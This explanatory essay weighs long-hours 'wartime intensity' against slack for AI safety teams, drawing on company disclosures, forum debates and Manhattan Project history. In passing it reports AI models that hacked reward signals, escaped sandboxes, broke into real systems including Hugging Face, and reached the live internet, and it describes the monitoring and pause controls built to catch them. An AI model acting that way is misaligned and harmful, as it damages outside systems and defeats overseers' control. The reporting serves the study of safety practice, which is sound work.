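# Whether mission-driven intensity is compatible with careful AI safety work

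## What the question asks and what AI safety teams do

AI safety teams at AI companies find, measure and reduce the dangers of the models their employers build. Some can delay a release. These companies move fast, and people in the field disagree about whether safety staff should share their colleagues' long hours and sense of emergency, or whether those habits make their work worse.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks. Engineers, product staff and managers are all working weekends to meet the date. The safety team still has to run tests and write a report before someone decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The team can work weekends too and get through more of the tests, keep ordinary hours and run fewer, or ask for a later date, which nobody else at the company wants.

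A bad decision in AI safety work could do more harm than a bad decision about most software. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of the state's AI statute SB 53, gives one legal threshold for catastrophe, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The statute covers cases in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

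### Terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. In their analysis of SB 53, California State Assembly staff identified such companies by the "extraordinarily high amount of compute power" they use.

Crunch is a period of weeks or months in which a company expects its staff to work far beyond normal hours to meet a deadline. Companies often call it a sprint, and some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have described sprints of more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). Wartime intensity means working very long hours toward a single goal, justified by an urgent mission or a rival. Several top researchers have likened their own circumstances to war, according to Olson and Bobrowsky's *AI workers are putting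 in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025).

Slack is time, staff or money that the current plan leaves free for checking, rethinking or emergencies. A surge is a short burst of extra effort in an emergency, followed by recovery. Anthropic ran something close to a surge in the spring of 2026, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set strict exit criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company gave no figures for hours, so the engineers may have worked longer or only changed tasks, but the effort had a defined end. By contrast, Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that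 her field's pace seemed to have no "natural stopping point", a remark that PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* took from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Three things that "intensity" runs together

People who call a team intense may mean that its members are committed to a mission, work long hours, or face deadline pressure. These often occur together, but each can occur alone. A researcher can believe that her work is the most important thing she could do and still go home at six. Another can spend eighty hours a week on a question with no due date because he can't stop thinking about it. An evaluator who works forty hours a week is under severe deadline pressure if the model arrives on Monday and the company decides on Thursday whether to release it.

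Commitment and deadline pressure are harder to separate in real cases. Many of the researchers in the *Journal*'s report said they kept their hours by choice, and Sewak said she did not want to leave good ideas unexplored, which sounds like commitment. But she also called the work "a competition against time", PYMNTS reported, which sounds like a deadline, though one with no set date.

The three call for different remedies. Sending people home at six shortens their hours but doesn't help an evaluator who has only three days to test a model and would benefit from a later release date. Neither change does much for someone whose strain comes from believing that a mistake could kill people. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, seem to have had more than one of these problems. Several went on sick leave with stress, according to *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний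 жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about reporting by the *Financial Times*. The article attributed the institute's low morale both to the tight schedule for testing unreleased models and to fear about how fast the technology was spreading. A former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can itself produce a stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

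### Four kinds of safety work

Safety teams also do several quite different jobs, and a mistake may take anywhere from less than an hour to years to surface, depending on the job.

Some safety teams do open-ended research, such as studying why models misbehave or how to detect deception. Mistakes in this work lead researchers to believe something false, for example that a method makes models honest when it only makes them look honest, or that a danger is absent when it is only hard to see. A wrong paper causes no immediate failure, so the error can last until someone repeats the work or a model fails in a way the paper had ruled out. The error is easy to correct as long as nobody has built on it.

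A recent case at OpenAI shows why outside review matters. The company discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some models for the contents of their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is really doing. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident had probably done little damage. An outside researcher reviewed the argument in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and broadly agreed, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's extra worry about the accident.

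Pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the test window is the time evaluators have with the model before the release decision. The error to fear is a miss, where the model can do something dangerous but no test reveals it. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and found concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). A team with a two-week window might well have passed the model. Windows have since become shorter, and some testers told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days where they used to get weeks.

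When testers miss a dangerous ability, a user or an attacker usually discovers it after release. Whether the developer can then withdraw the model depends on how it was released. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and offering access only through an API (an online service that the developer runs). A developer can shut down its API, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. It cannot reverse an attack that has already happened in either case.

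Tests can also cause harm. Anthropic found that models under evaluation had broken into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, as arguing from such risks that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, a careful check in the last three weeks before release would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

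Some of that earlier danger lies in training environments, which are automatically scored tasks that developers use to train a model by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Engineers call this reward hacking, and Fortune (2026) gives cheating on an assessment as an example.

The habit can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments it knew to be exploitable, and in simulations the resulting model would break out of its sandbox, the sealed computing space meant to contain it, and attack other systems. By the spring of 2026, the company was making new environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic reported that it froze all changes for roughly a month, reviewed its existing environments and flagged over 10% of them for various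 faults.

In monitoring and incident response, staff watch models during training, testing and use, and respond to alarms. This is the fastest of the four jobs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which automatic detectors check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the teams must justify continuing rather than pausing, a tired responder paged at night does not have to argue for a halt.

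People monitoring AI systems can miss an alarm or dismiss a correct one. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about some of its training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. With good detectors and someone available to respond, problems can be caught within minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the replay, the new system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and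 more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, which is ample time for a person to act if they believe the alarm.

OpenAI has built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Stopping a model does not undo the theft or publication of data that has already happened.

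Sign-off is the decision that a model may be trained further, used internally or released. Safety staff supply the evidence, and senior people usually decide. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind sends its cases to internal councils. Developers used to treat release as the main point for sign-off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

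If decision-makers hold back a harmless model, they see the effects at once, because they miss a release date and a rival gains a lead, and they can correct the mistake by releasing the model. If they approve a dangerous one, they may not find out for months, and the damage may be irreparable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A wrong decision to continue training is easier to correct if someone notices it early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

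### What "compatible" can mean

Somebody who asks whether intensity is compatible with careful work may be asking about a person, a team or a company.

For an individual evaluator, the question is whether they can work eighty hours in a week and still read the last transcript as closely as the first. Some people will say they can, but they may be poor judges of this.

Unlike someone working alone, the members of a team can sleep in turns, read each other's conclusions, or keep one colleague off the schedule so that person can review the work fresh. But a team can also fail where each member would have succeeded alone, if everyone is too busy to read what the others have written.

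A company may be able to move fast while its checks stay careful. Its product staff would work weekends, its safety staff would not, and the launch would wait for the safety staff if necessary. Anthropic defines pacing within a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so the question for a company is whether it makes such decisions when a launch date is near. Anthropic produced training environments faster than it could review them, which can happen even when every reviewer is well rested. A study of exhausted individuals may therefore settle the question for a person without settling it for a company.

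### The two positions

Those who favour wartime intensity believe that hard problems are solved by small groups of exceptional people who do almost nothing else for a time, as in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AI models improve every few months, and safety research protects nobody if it arrives after the model it was meant for. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, described his field as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", according to PYMNTS. Small teams also spend less time talking. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, defended job cuts in October 2025 by saying that decisions would take fewer conversations. Batson and Wang were talking about AI work in general, but advocates apply the same reasoning to safety. They think the team with three weeks left should work weekends, because it will learn something from every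 extra test of a model the public will soon be using.

Those who favour slack say work on catastrophic risk is largely a matter of noticing that something is wrong and being willing to say so, and that people do both worse when they are exhausted or close to a deadline. Because many errors go unnoticed and some can't be undone, they would rather spend an hour rechecking a result than running another test, and would rather move the deadline than overwork the staff. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Chen was talking about the pace of development, but those who favour slack apply the same lesson to working hours. They want the team to keep its normal hours,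 list the tests that won't fit into three weeks, and make whoever signs off choose between waiting for those tests and releasing the model without them.

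## The arguments for wartime intensity and for slack

Advocates of intensity start from the point that a safety finding is most useful before the decision it bears on. If a company releases a model on Wednesday and an evaluator discovers on Friday that it can help someone make a biological weapon, the public has already had access to it for two days. When a safety team can't move the release date, its own hours are about the only thing it can still change, and some tests won't get done if evaluators go home at six.

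The argument that safety work must be finished before launch is hard to rebut for the evaluation of a particular model, but it is weaker for open-ended research. A method for detecting deception that arrives a month after one model launches will still be in time for the next, so researchers who exhaust themselves to finish it by launch day gain a month at most. Launch dates are also not always fixed. When Anthropic moved its engineers to security work in the spring of 2026, it also paused most new product features, so managers can evidently delay a product when they want to.

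### Small teams and long hours

Advocates also have a reason to keep teams small, because the number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate grows faster than headcount. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and fifty make 1,225. A manager who needs more work done therefore has a reason to lengthen the week instead of hiring. Six people working 60 hours a week and nine working 40 both supply 360 hours, but the six have 15 pairs to coordinate and the nine have 36.

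The formula gives only an upper limit, and few organisations come near it, because managers divide people into groups so that most of them never need to speak to each other. In safety work, some of the conversation is also checking. When one evaluator asks another to read a transcript and say whether the model was cheating, the hour counts as coordination, but it may be the most useful hour of the day. The team of nine has three more people who can do that reading.

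Another argument for intensity concerns morale. People who share a purpose will put up with a great deal, but advocates think a few half-hearted colleagues can spoil that willingness. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made this point in a February 2025 memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's family of AI models. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity", according to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. He wrote that people who did the bare minimum were unproductive and could be "highly demoralizing to everyone else". The work was urgent, he said, because "the final race to AGI is afoot" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people).

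Brin also warned against working more than 60 hours a week, though this is repeated less often. AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025) quotes him as writing that some people put in a lot more "but can burn out or lose creativity". So he agrees with the advocates of slack that long hours eventually damage the work, but disagrees about where the damage begins. He offered the number as his own experience. He was also writing to people who build a product, and the best number of hours for writing code may not be the best for noticing problems in an evaluation.

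Google did well afterwards. Analysts praised its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that December that the company's shares had risen about 8% since the release. But it would be rash to credit the hours Brin recommended. His memo didn't change the official policy of three days a week in the office, and it isn't known how many of the Gemini staff took his advice. Google had also led AI research for years before ChatGPT caught it off guard, so it had much more than effort to help it recover.

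Advocates also worry that a safety team keeping office hours will lose influence. In a company that works weekends, engineers make decisions on Saturday that the safety team hears about on Monday, and managers who have waited twice for a safety report may stop asking for one. This seems a fair description of how offices work, but how much it matters depends on the team's powers. If the company needs the team's approval to release a model, people will listen to the team whatever hours it works. A team that can only advise has to be there when engineers make decisions. But working those hours can also make the team less willing to delay a launch, because people who have given up four weekends for a launch date tend to want the date to hold.

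### A company without release dates

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a clear example of the elite-team idea in AI safety. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 solely to build a safe AI that far exceeds human abilities. In their founding statement, they promise a "lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled). They plan to make their AI more capable "as fast as possible", as long as safety stays ahead of capabilities.

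The founders promise freedom from "management overhead or product cycles" and insulation from short-term commercial pressures, without calling for long hours. They kept the small team and the single goal but tried to remove the deadline. A supporter of slack could accept most of this, though perhaps not the phrase "as fast as possible".

Investors are paying for such freedom for now. When SSI was founded, Hetzner (2024) observed that its founders hadn't made clear how they would cover its costs and earn investors a return. SSI raised $1 billion before it was four months old, and investors have since valued it at a reported $32 billion. Nvidia then invested another $5 billion, bringing the reported total to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. In July 2026, SSI also gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform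 (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be about to show its first product.

SSI went more than two years without a product, which suggests that it has so far stayed protected from commercial pressure. Researchers founded 29 such independent laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% of the labs had released anything commercial, according to figures from The Economist that Singh cites. Outsiders can't judge whether this arrangement makes AI safer until SSI shows its work. A safety team inside a company that releases a model every few months couldn't copy the arrangement, because the company's customers are waiting for the next model.

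### Startups and the missing failures

Advocates of intensity often appeal to startups. Some AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area now follow "996", a 72-hour schedule of nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" model*, describes Rilla, a company that told people in its job listings not to apply unless they were excited about working roughly 70 hours a week. Will Gao, its head of growth, said that nearly all of its 80 employees kept the 996 schedule, and spoke of a young subculture "who grew up listening to stories of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates". Harry Stebbings, an investor, said that winning now required working seven days a week.

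The small team that built Apple's first Macintosh under Steve Jobs is a familiar example of intense work that succeeded. People remember the team because they remember the computer. Judging whether intensity works would also require knowing about the teams that worked just as hard and produced nothing, but few people tell stories about them. Drawing conclusions from the successes alone is an error statisticians call survivorship bias.

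Studying only successful companies can make a harmful practice look helpful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 startups work 72-hour weeks and the other 100 keep ordinary hours. Suppose too that long hours cut a firm's chance of success from 4% to 2%, so that 18 firms with long hours succeed and four with ordinary hours do. A reporter who interviews all 22 successful firms will find that 82% of them worked 72-hour weeks, and may well conclude that long hours help startups succeed.

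Success can also cause long hours. A startup whose product is selling has more work to do, and its staff may stay late because things are going well. To tell which causes which, a researcher would have to pick the firms before anyone knew which would succeed, record their hours and follow all of them.

Ivee Miller, an investor at Balderton Capital, did bring up the failures. Nolan reported that she called burnout one of the three main reasons early-stage ventures fail and "literally a bad reason to invest". If she's right, the failed companies would support a very different conclusion from the Macintosh. But she made the remark in an online argument and gave no figures. Founders who ran out of money may also prefer to blame burnout, so startup stories can't settle the question for either side.

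They would also be a poor guide to safety work even with perfect data. An investor who backs twenty startups can lose money on nineteen and still do very well from the twentieth, but it would be unacceptable for a team looking for dangerous capabilities to fail nineteen times out of twenty.

### When an emergency justifies sacrifice

The most careful argument for slack within the AI safety world is Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). Salamon, who had been thinking about AI safety since about 2008, kept meeting people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. Salamon argued that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and whether anyone knows what to do about it.

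The time available matters because overwork now reduces what a person can do later. Somebody with five hours to deal with a problem may sensibly skip a night's sleep, but somebody with a year will get more done by sleeping normally tonight. Salamon thinks exercise, savings and the goodwill of friends work the same way, each on its own timescale.

Knowing the remedy matters because overwork speeds progress along one path but weakens abilities that would be useful on many. Her example is a person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. That person knows exactly what will help, so it may be worth working long hours at a mind-numbing job. A person who doesn't know what will help is better off keeping their health, curiosity and knowledge of other fields, because they can't tell which of these they will need.

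By this standard, Salamon judged in 2022 that AI risk didn't justify burning oneself out. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period came in only a couple of years, or in more than thirty. She gave more weight to the other consideration, that "our maps are not accurate". She still liked to see people push their limits on work that excited them, and admitted that this can blur into the overwork she was warning about.

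Part of this argument is now dated. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that people in the field agree "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity", a remark Singh repeats. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not. Someone who believes so little time is left has a stronger case for sacrifice than Salamon's readers had, although a year is still long enough for lack of sleep to do harm.

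Her point about remedies has held up better. Singh writes that researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee that an advanced system will behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and that tests can reveal failures but can't prove that none remain. Zvi is blunter in one of his headings, "There Is No Plan".

Salamon was writing about whole lives and careers, but her two conditions are more useful when applied to one job at a time. An incident responder paged at three in the morning has a very short emergency and knows the remedy, which is to pause the model, so they should get up. An evaluator with three weeks and a list of tests is in a similar position, at least for the tests on the list, and could reasonably work a few weekends. But when the next model arrives six weeks later and the three weeks start again, the short emergencies add up to a long one. The list also covers only dangers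 that somebody has already thought of, and noticing others takes the kind of general alertness Salamon wanted people to protect.

Holden Karnofsky has described heroic effort from the inside in research, where the remedy is least known. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, set itself a deadline of Thanksgiving 2007 to publish recommendations on five causes. As the date approached, the staff were working through the night and cutting planned content. They published their recommendations on one cause on 6 December and on another some time later. They hoped to publish the rest in January but managed it in about May. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky concluded that the trouble was having no idea how much work lay ahead. He thinks that on problems of this kind, rethinking the plan is among the most productive things people can do, and that a superhuman push at the end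 may leave them "exhausted, demoralized and still not close to done".

Karnofsky thinks deadlines are useful because without one, people study everything in too much depth and take roughly forever. He sets himself absurdly tight ones, which force him to write down what he already thinks, and he forgives himself when he misses them. That leniency makes the tight deadlines bearable, but a company with a launch date can't offer it to its safety researchers.

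### What Salamon's readers replied

A commenter called Buck made the best case against her, with many hedges. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good by trying the 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. This is more likely if work done now is worth much more than work done later, when many more people will have joined the field.

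The last condition matters a great deal. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for two years, then burns out and quits for good, while another works 35 equally good hours a week for ten years. If each year's work is worth 80% of the previous year's, the second researcher contributes about 45% more in total. If it is worth only half, the first contributes about 29% more. Their contributions are equal when the value of work falls by roughly 35% a year.

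Salamon conceded that people working 60 obsessive hours a week would probably get more done if a single engineering project were all that mattered and it had only a year or two to run. But she didn't think the world was like that. She argued that a newcomer who keeps learning will be more productive in two years, which might roughly offset the fall in the value of work over that time, and that someone who misses the hiring bar at one organisation can still be useful elsewhere. She also thought the field was confused enough to need people who notice small mismatches between what they are doing and what makes sense. She expected this quality to be more common among people working 35 hours than 60, though she had no data for that. By her own account, she had decided in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only five or ten years before others took over, so it was all right to cut corners, but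 in 2022 she still considered herself a non-negligible part of the effort.

Buck agreed with "a bunch of this". Another reader thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job to find out whether it breaks you, and suggested trying several jobs to find one where such hours are sustainable. One commenter wrote that insight doesn't seem to depend on hours worked, citing the mathematician June Huh, who works short days, as an extreme example. His case is only one example, though, and is no stronger as evidence than a single brilliant company that works long hours.

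Other readers doubted that free time is as valuable as Salamon made it sound. One wrote that much of ordinary life consists of texting friends and watching YouTube, which makes people happy but builds no particular capacity. If the extra hours of work come from that time, little is lost. Another asked how an hour spent on Egyptology could possibly do more good than an hour spent on AI risk. Salamon's list of helpful resources, which runs from engineering skill to "spiritual health", doesn't really settle that question. Her side would do better to argue that rest restores attention however a person spends it, which is at least a claim someone can test.

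A commenter named Rob, who liked the post, worried that it pushed everyone in the same direction. He thought many people need to hear nearly the opposite, that they are asking too little of themselves and won't break if they take on something harder. He's surely right about some people, but it's less clear that any of them work at the companies where staff report 90-hour sprints.

Readers disputed the cause of burnout. One suggested that people in this field are prone to depression anyway and might neglect themselves whatever they worked on. Another blamed poor working conditions, meaning high expectations combined with little power and few resources, or empty promises of support. If those conditions are the main cause, a company could shorten the week without fixing the problem. Salamon had heard people use the emergency as a reason not to spend managers' time on fixing such conditions.

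### Effort and judgment

In June 2026, Elias Schmied made a different case for slack, one that doesn't depend on burnout. He starts from the fact that people who work on AI safety can't be certain they are doing any good. They might help to pass a bad law, discover something that speeds up dangerous AI, or reassure the public when it ought to be worried, so they need to keep judging their own work honestly. Schmied argues that trying very hard interferes with this, because people who push toward a goal bend the evidence to justify it and have less time to reflect. Other things being equal, he concludes, they should try less hard. He thinks the argument is much weaker for those working on the health of people alive today, who can be surer whether their work helps or harms.

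How much weight this deserves depends on how likely the harm is, and Schmied doubts some of his own examples. The harm is easy to imagine in pre-release evaluation. Managers may hold back a model if they know that nobody has tested it for a certain danger, but not if they have read a clean report. A test that misses a danger can therefore do more damage than no test, and an evaluator who works hard to produce many such tests quickly is increasing the risk.

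The weak step in the argument is the one from effort to bad judgment. Schmied cites no study for it and says only that it is well known in psychology. He also speculates that wanting something and expecting it are hard to tell apart in the mind. One reader replied that the two are very different, since people want things that aren't yet so and believe things that already are. The argument doesn't need this speculation if effort makes ordinary wishful thinking worse.

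A reviewer looking back on Salamon's post described how that might happen, recalling being drawn to emergencies because every move felt forced. Someone putting out a fire doesn't have to weigh options or feel awkward about the choice. That is a relief, but it is a bad frame of mind for someone whose job is to ask whether the launch should go ahead.

Schmied's first commenter accepted the argument but disliked the conclusion. The commenter said that questioning your own plan is also hard work, so perhaps people should push less hard in a direction they have already chosen and save their effort for questioning it. Schmied answered that consciously trying to be objective may help less than easing off. Another reader thought such attempts could be biased in the same way, and expected the people who most needed the advice to be the quickest to explain it away.

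The commenter seems to be right, at least about safety teams. What Schmied describes comes from wanting a particular result, and an evaluator who badly wants the launch to succeed will still want that at 40 hours a week. Shorter hours leave more time for second thoughts but don't remove the wish. The outside researcher who checked OpenAI's reasoning about its chain-of-thought accident had less reason to hope for a comfortable answer.

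### One breakthrough or twenty hazards

Specifying whether a team needs to succeed once or every time resolves some of the disagreement.

Suppose a research team working ordinary hours can make 20 attempts at a hard problem in a year, each with a 5% chance of a breakthrough. Its chance of at least one breakthrough is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the team works long hours and makes 30 attempts, but fatigue lowers the chance of each to 4%, the chance of at least one breakthrough still rises to 71%. The longer hours would improve the team's odds unless fatigue lowered the chance of each attempt to about 3.4%, a drop of almost a third.

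Suppose an evaluation team must catch all 20 separate hazards in a model. If a rested evaluator misses 1% of hazards, the chance of catching them all is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If fatigue doubles the miss rate to 2%, the chance drops to 67%. That one-point increase would be hard to notice in a single test, but it raises the risk of missing at least one hazard from 18% to 33%.

These figures optimistically assume that each attempt or test succeeds or fails independently of the others, but evaluators who share a blind spot will miss the same things. The doubled miss rate is also made up, and the case for slack depends heavily on whether tired people really get that much worse. The example understates the research team's risk by assuming that failed attempts do no harm. In real safety research, an attempt can fail by appearing to succeed. If tired researchers produce more of these false successes,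 and other people build on them, the extra ten attempts could leave the field worse off.

The example also favors the rested evaluators by assuming they finish. Suppose that at ordinary hours they can test for only 15 of the 20 hazards in their three weeks. Their chance of catching all 20 is then zero. If long hours let them get through the whole list, their chance is 67%, even at the higher miss rate. So if the company will release the model on schedule regardless and ignore what the team left untested, the evaluators should work weekends. At their usual pace, they would need one more week to finish the remaining five tests.

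## Two crash programmes: the Manhattan Project and NASA's Mars missions of the late 1990s

Invented miss rates can illustrate how long hours might help or harm a team, but they are not evidence of what happened to real people who worked them. The Manhattan Project of the Second World War is a famous example of intense wartime work that succeeded. NASA's Mars missions of the late 1990s are less famous, but some succeeded and others failed, and investigators compared them.

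### The size of the Manhattan Project

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, fits the picture of a small elite team, but the Manhattan Project as a whole does not. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret report on the project's staffing. The bomb was little more than a theory in late 1942, but by June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people. Because turnover was high, Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. He rounds this to half a million, or about one American in 250. His graph shows a couple of thousand employees at most at Los Alamos.

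The laboratory may have been somewhat larger than that. The Science History Institute's *Life on 'The Mesa'* puts the number of women there at about 640, or 11% of the workforce, which implies a total of nearly 6,000 people. Wellerstein's graph counts contractors' employees, so soldiers may explain the difference. Even at the higher figure, more than nine in ten people on the project worked elsewhere, mostly building and running the plants that made the bomb material at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

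The hours at Los Alamos were as long as advocates of intensity suppose. People typically worked 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week, according to the Science History Institute. The lower end of that range, 72 hours a week, matches the 996 schedule of today's startups. People still took time off, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation has collected memories of dances and dormitory parties at the end of those weeks. Despite its hurry, the laboratory also held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff learned how their own work fitted with everyone else's. Groves, the general in charge of the project, thought the colloquium did more for morale than for sharing information.

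Things were different at the big plants. An average of 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month, and three resigned for every one who was fired. Of those who resigned, 26% gave illness as the reason, 13% poor working conditions and 7% poor living conditions, according to Wellerstein. A reader of his article quoted a Hanford supervisor, Robert Bubenzer, who remembered heavy drinking, depression and a number of nervous breakdowns. Bubenzer blamed loneliness and a camp that felt like a prison, and did not mention working hours in that passage.

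The project coped with these losses by hiring, and it had made more than 600,000 hires by the end of 1946. A company with enough money can replace builders this way. Replacing a fifth of its evaluators every month would be much harder, because few people can do the job and newcomers need time to learn what a suspicious transcript looks like.

### Several routes at once

The Manhattan Project moved so fast partly because people worked long hours, and partly because its leaders funded several solutions to the same problem at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reconstructs this strategy from histories of the project.

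They did this because they knew so little. In October 1942, General Leslie Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate how much material one bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, but they told him they might be wrong by a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, while plutonium had to come from a kind of reactor that nobody had yet built. The bomb also had to bring the material together quickly enough to explode. The gun design fired one piece into another, while the implosion design used explosives to crush a core evenly from all sides. The project pursued both materials and, at first, two ways of separating uranium. Los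 Alamos put most of its effort into the gun and kept a small group working on implosion as a back-up. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

Suppose each route to a goal has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. Adding one back-up raises the chance of success to 75%, a second raises it to 87.5%, and a third to about 94%. Each back-up adds half as much as the one before. Lenfle notes that economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of extra routes fell off quickly after three or four.

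The back-up design saved the plutonium bomb in 1944. Los Alamos had based its design for a plutonium gun on tiny samples from a cyclotron. In April it received the first plutonium from a reactor, and found that the new material's atoms split spontaneously about five times as often. By July the scientists were sure that in a gun, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. The project now had no working design for a plutonium bomb, and because the uranium plants were behind schedule, it didn't have enough uranium for a uranium bomb either.

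Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, reorganised it within two weeks and moved most of its people to implosion. He could do so because a few of them had already worked on implosion for more than a year, though others thought it might be impossible. The project also returned to thermal diffusion, a method of separating uranium that it had earlier rejected. Its leaders had treated the separation methods as rivals, but now they realised that one plant could enrich the uranium slightly and pass it to the next, and they eventually linked three plants in a row. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb.

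On 18 July 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the laboratory should stop part of its work on the plutonium gun, but in a way that let it restart at any time in the next month without losing more than a month. He explained that the measurements were new and the scientists might have misread them.

All this was slack in staff and money, but the project had almost none in its schedule. Groves skipped the pilot plants and, like vaccine developers in the Covid-19 pandemic, built factories before anyone knew that the product would work. He later wrote that the project could never wait for proof of one step before taking the next. He spent money to save time, and if one method was good and another promising, his rule was to build both plants, because "time was more important than money". But the implosion bomb was so uncertain that he reluctantly made time for an expensive check, letting Oppenheimer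 explode one in the desert first, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

The hurry did bring the bomb sooner. Lenfle believes that with more time, the leaders would have done more basic research before building anything, and the bomb would have arrived years later. It's much harder to tell how much of the speed came from 80-hour weeks and how much from the $2 billion budget. Lenfle studied a single project with almost unlimited resources, though he argues that others can use its methods. A frontier developer that asks its safety team to work weekends but pays for only one way of testing a model is copying the project's long hours without its back-up approaches.

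### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project also had to assess a catastrophic risk. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can react with each other and release energy if they get hot enough. Some physicists wondered whether a bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to start this reaction, which would then heat the next layer of air, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

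Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the problem to his colleague Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown such a fire to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question, according to a transcript that undefined314 quoted on the website Physics Forums.

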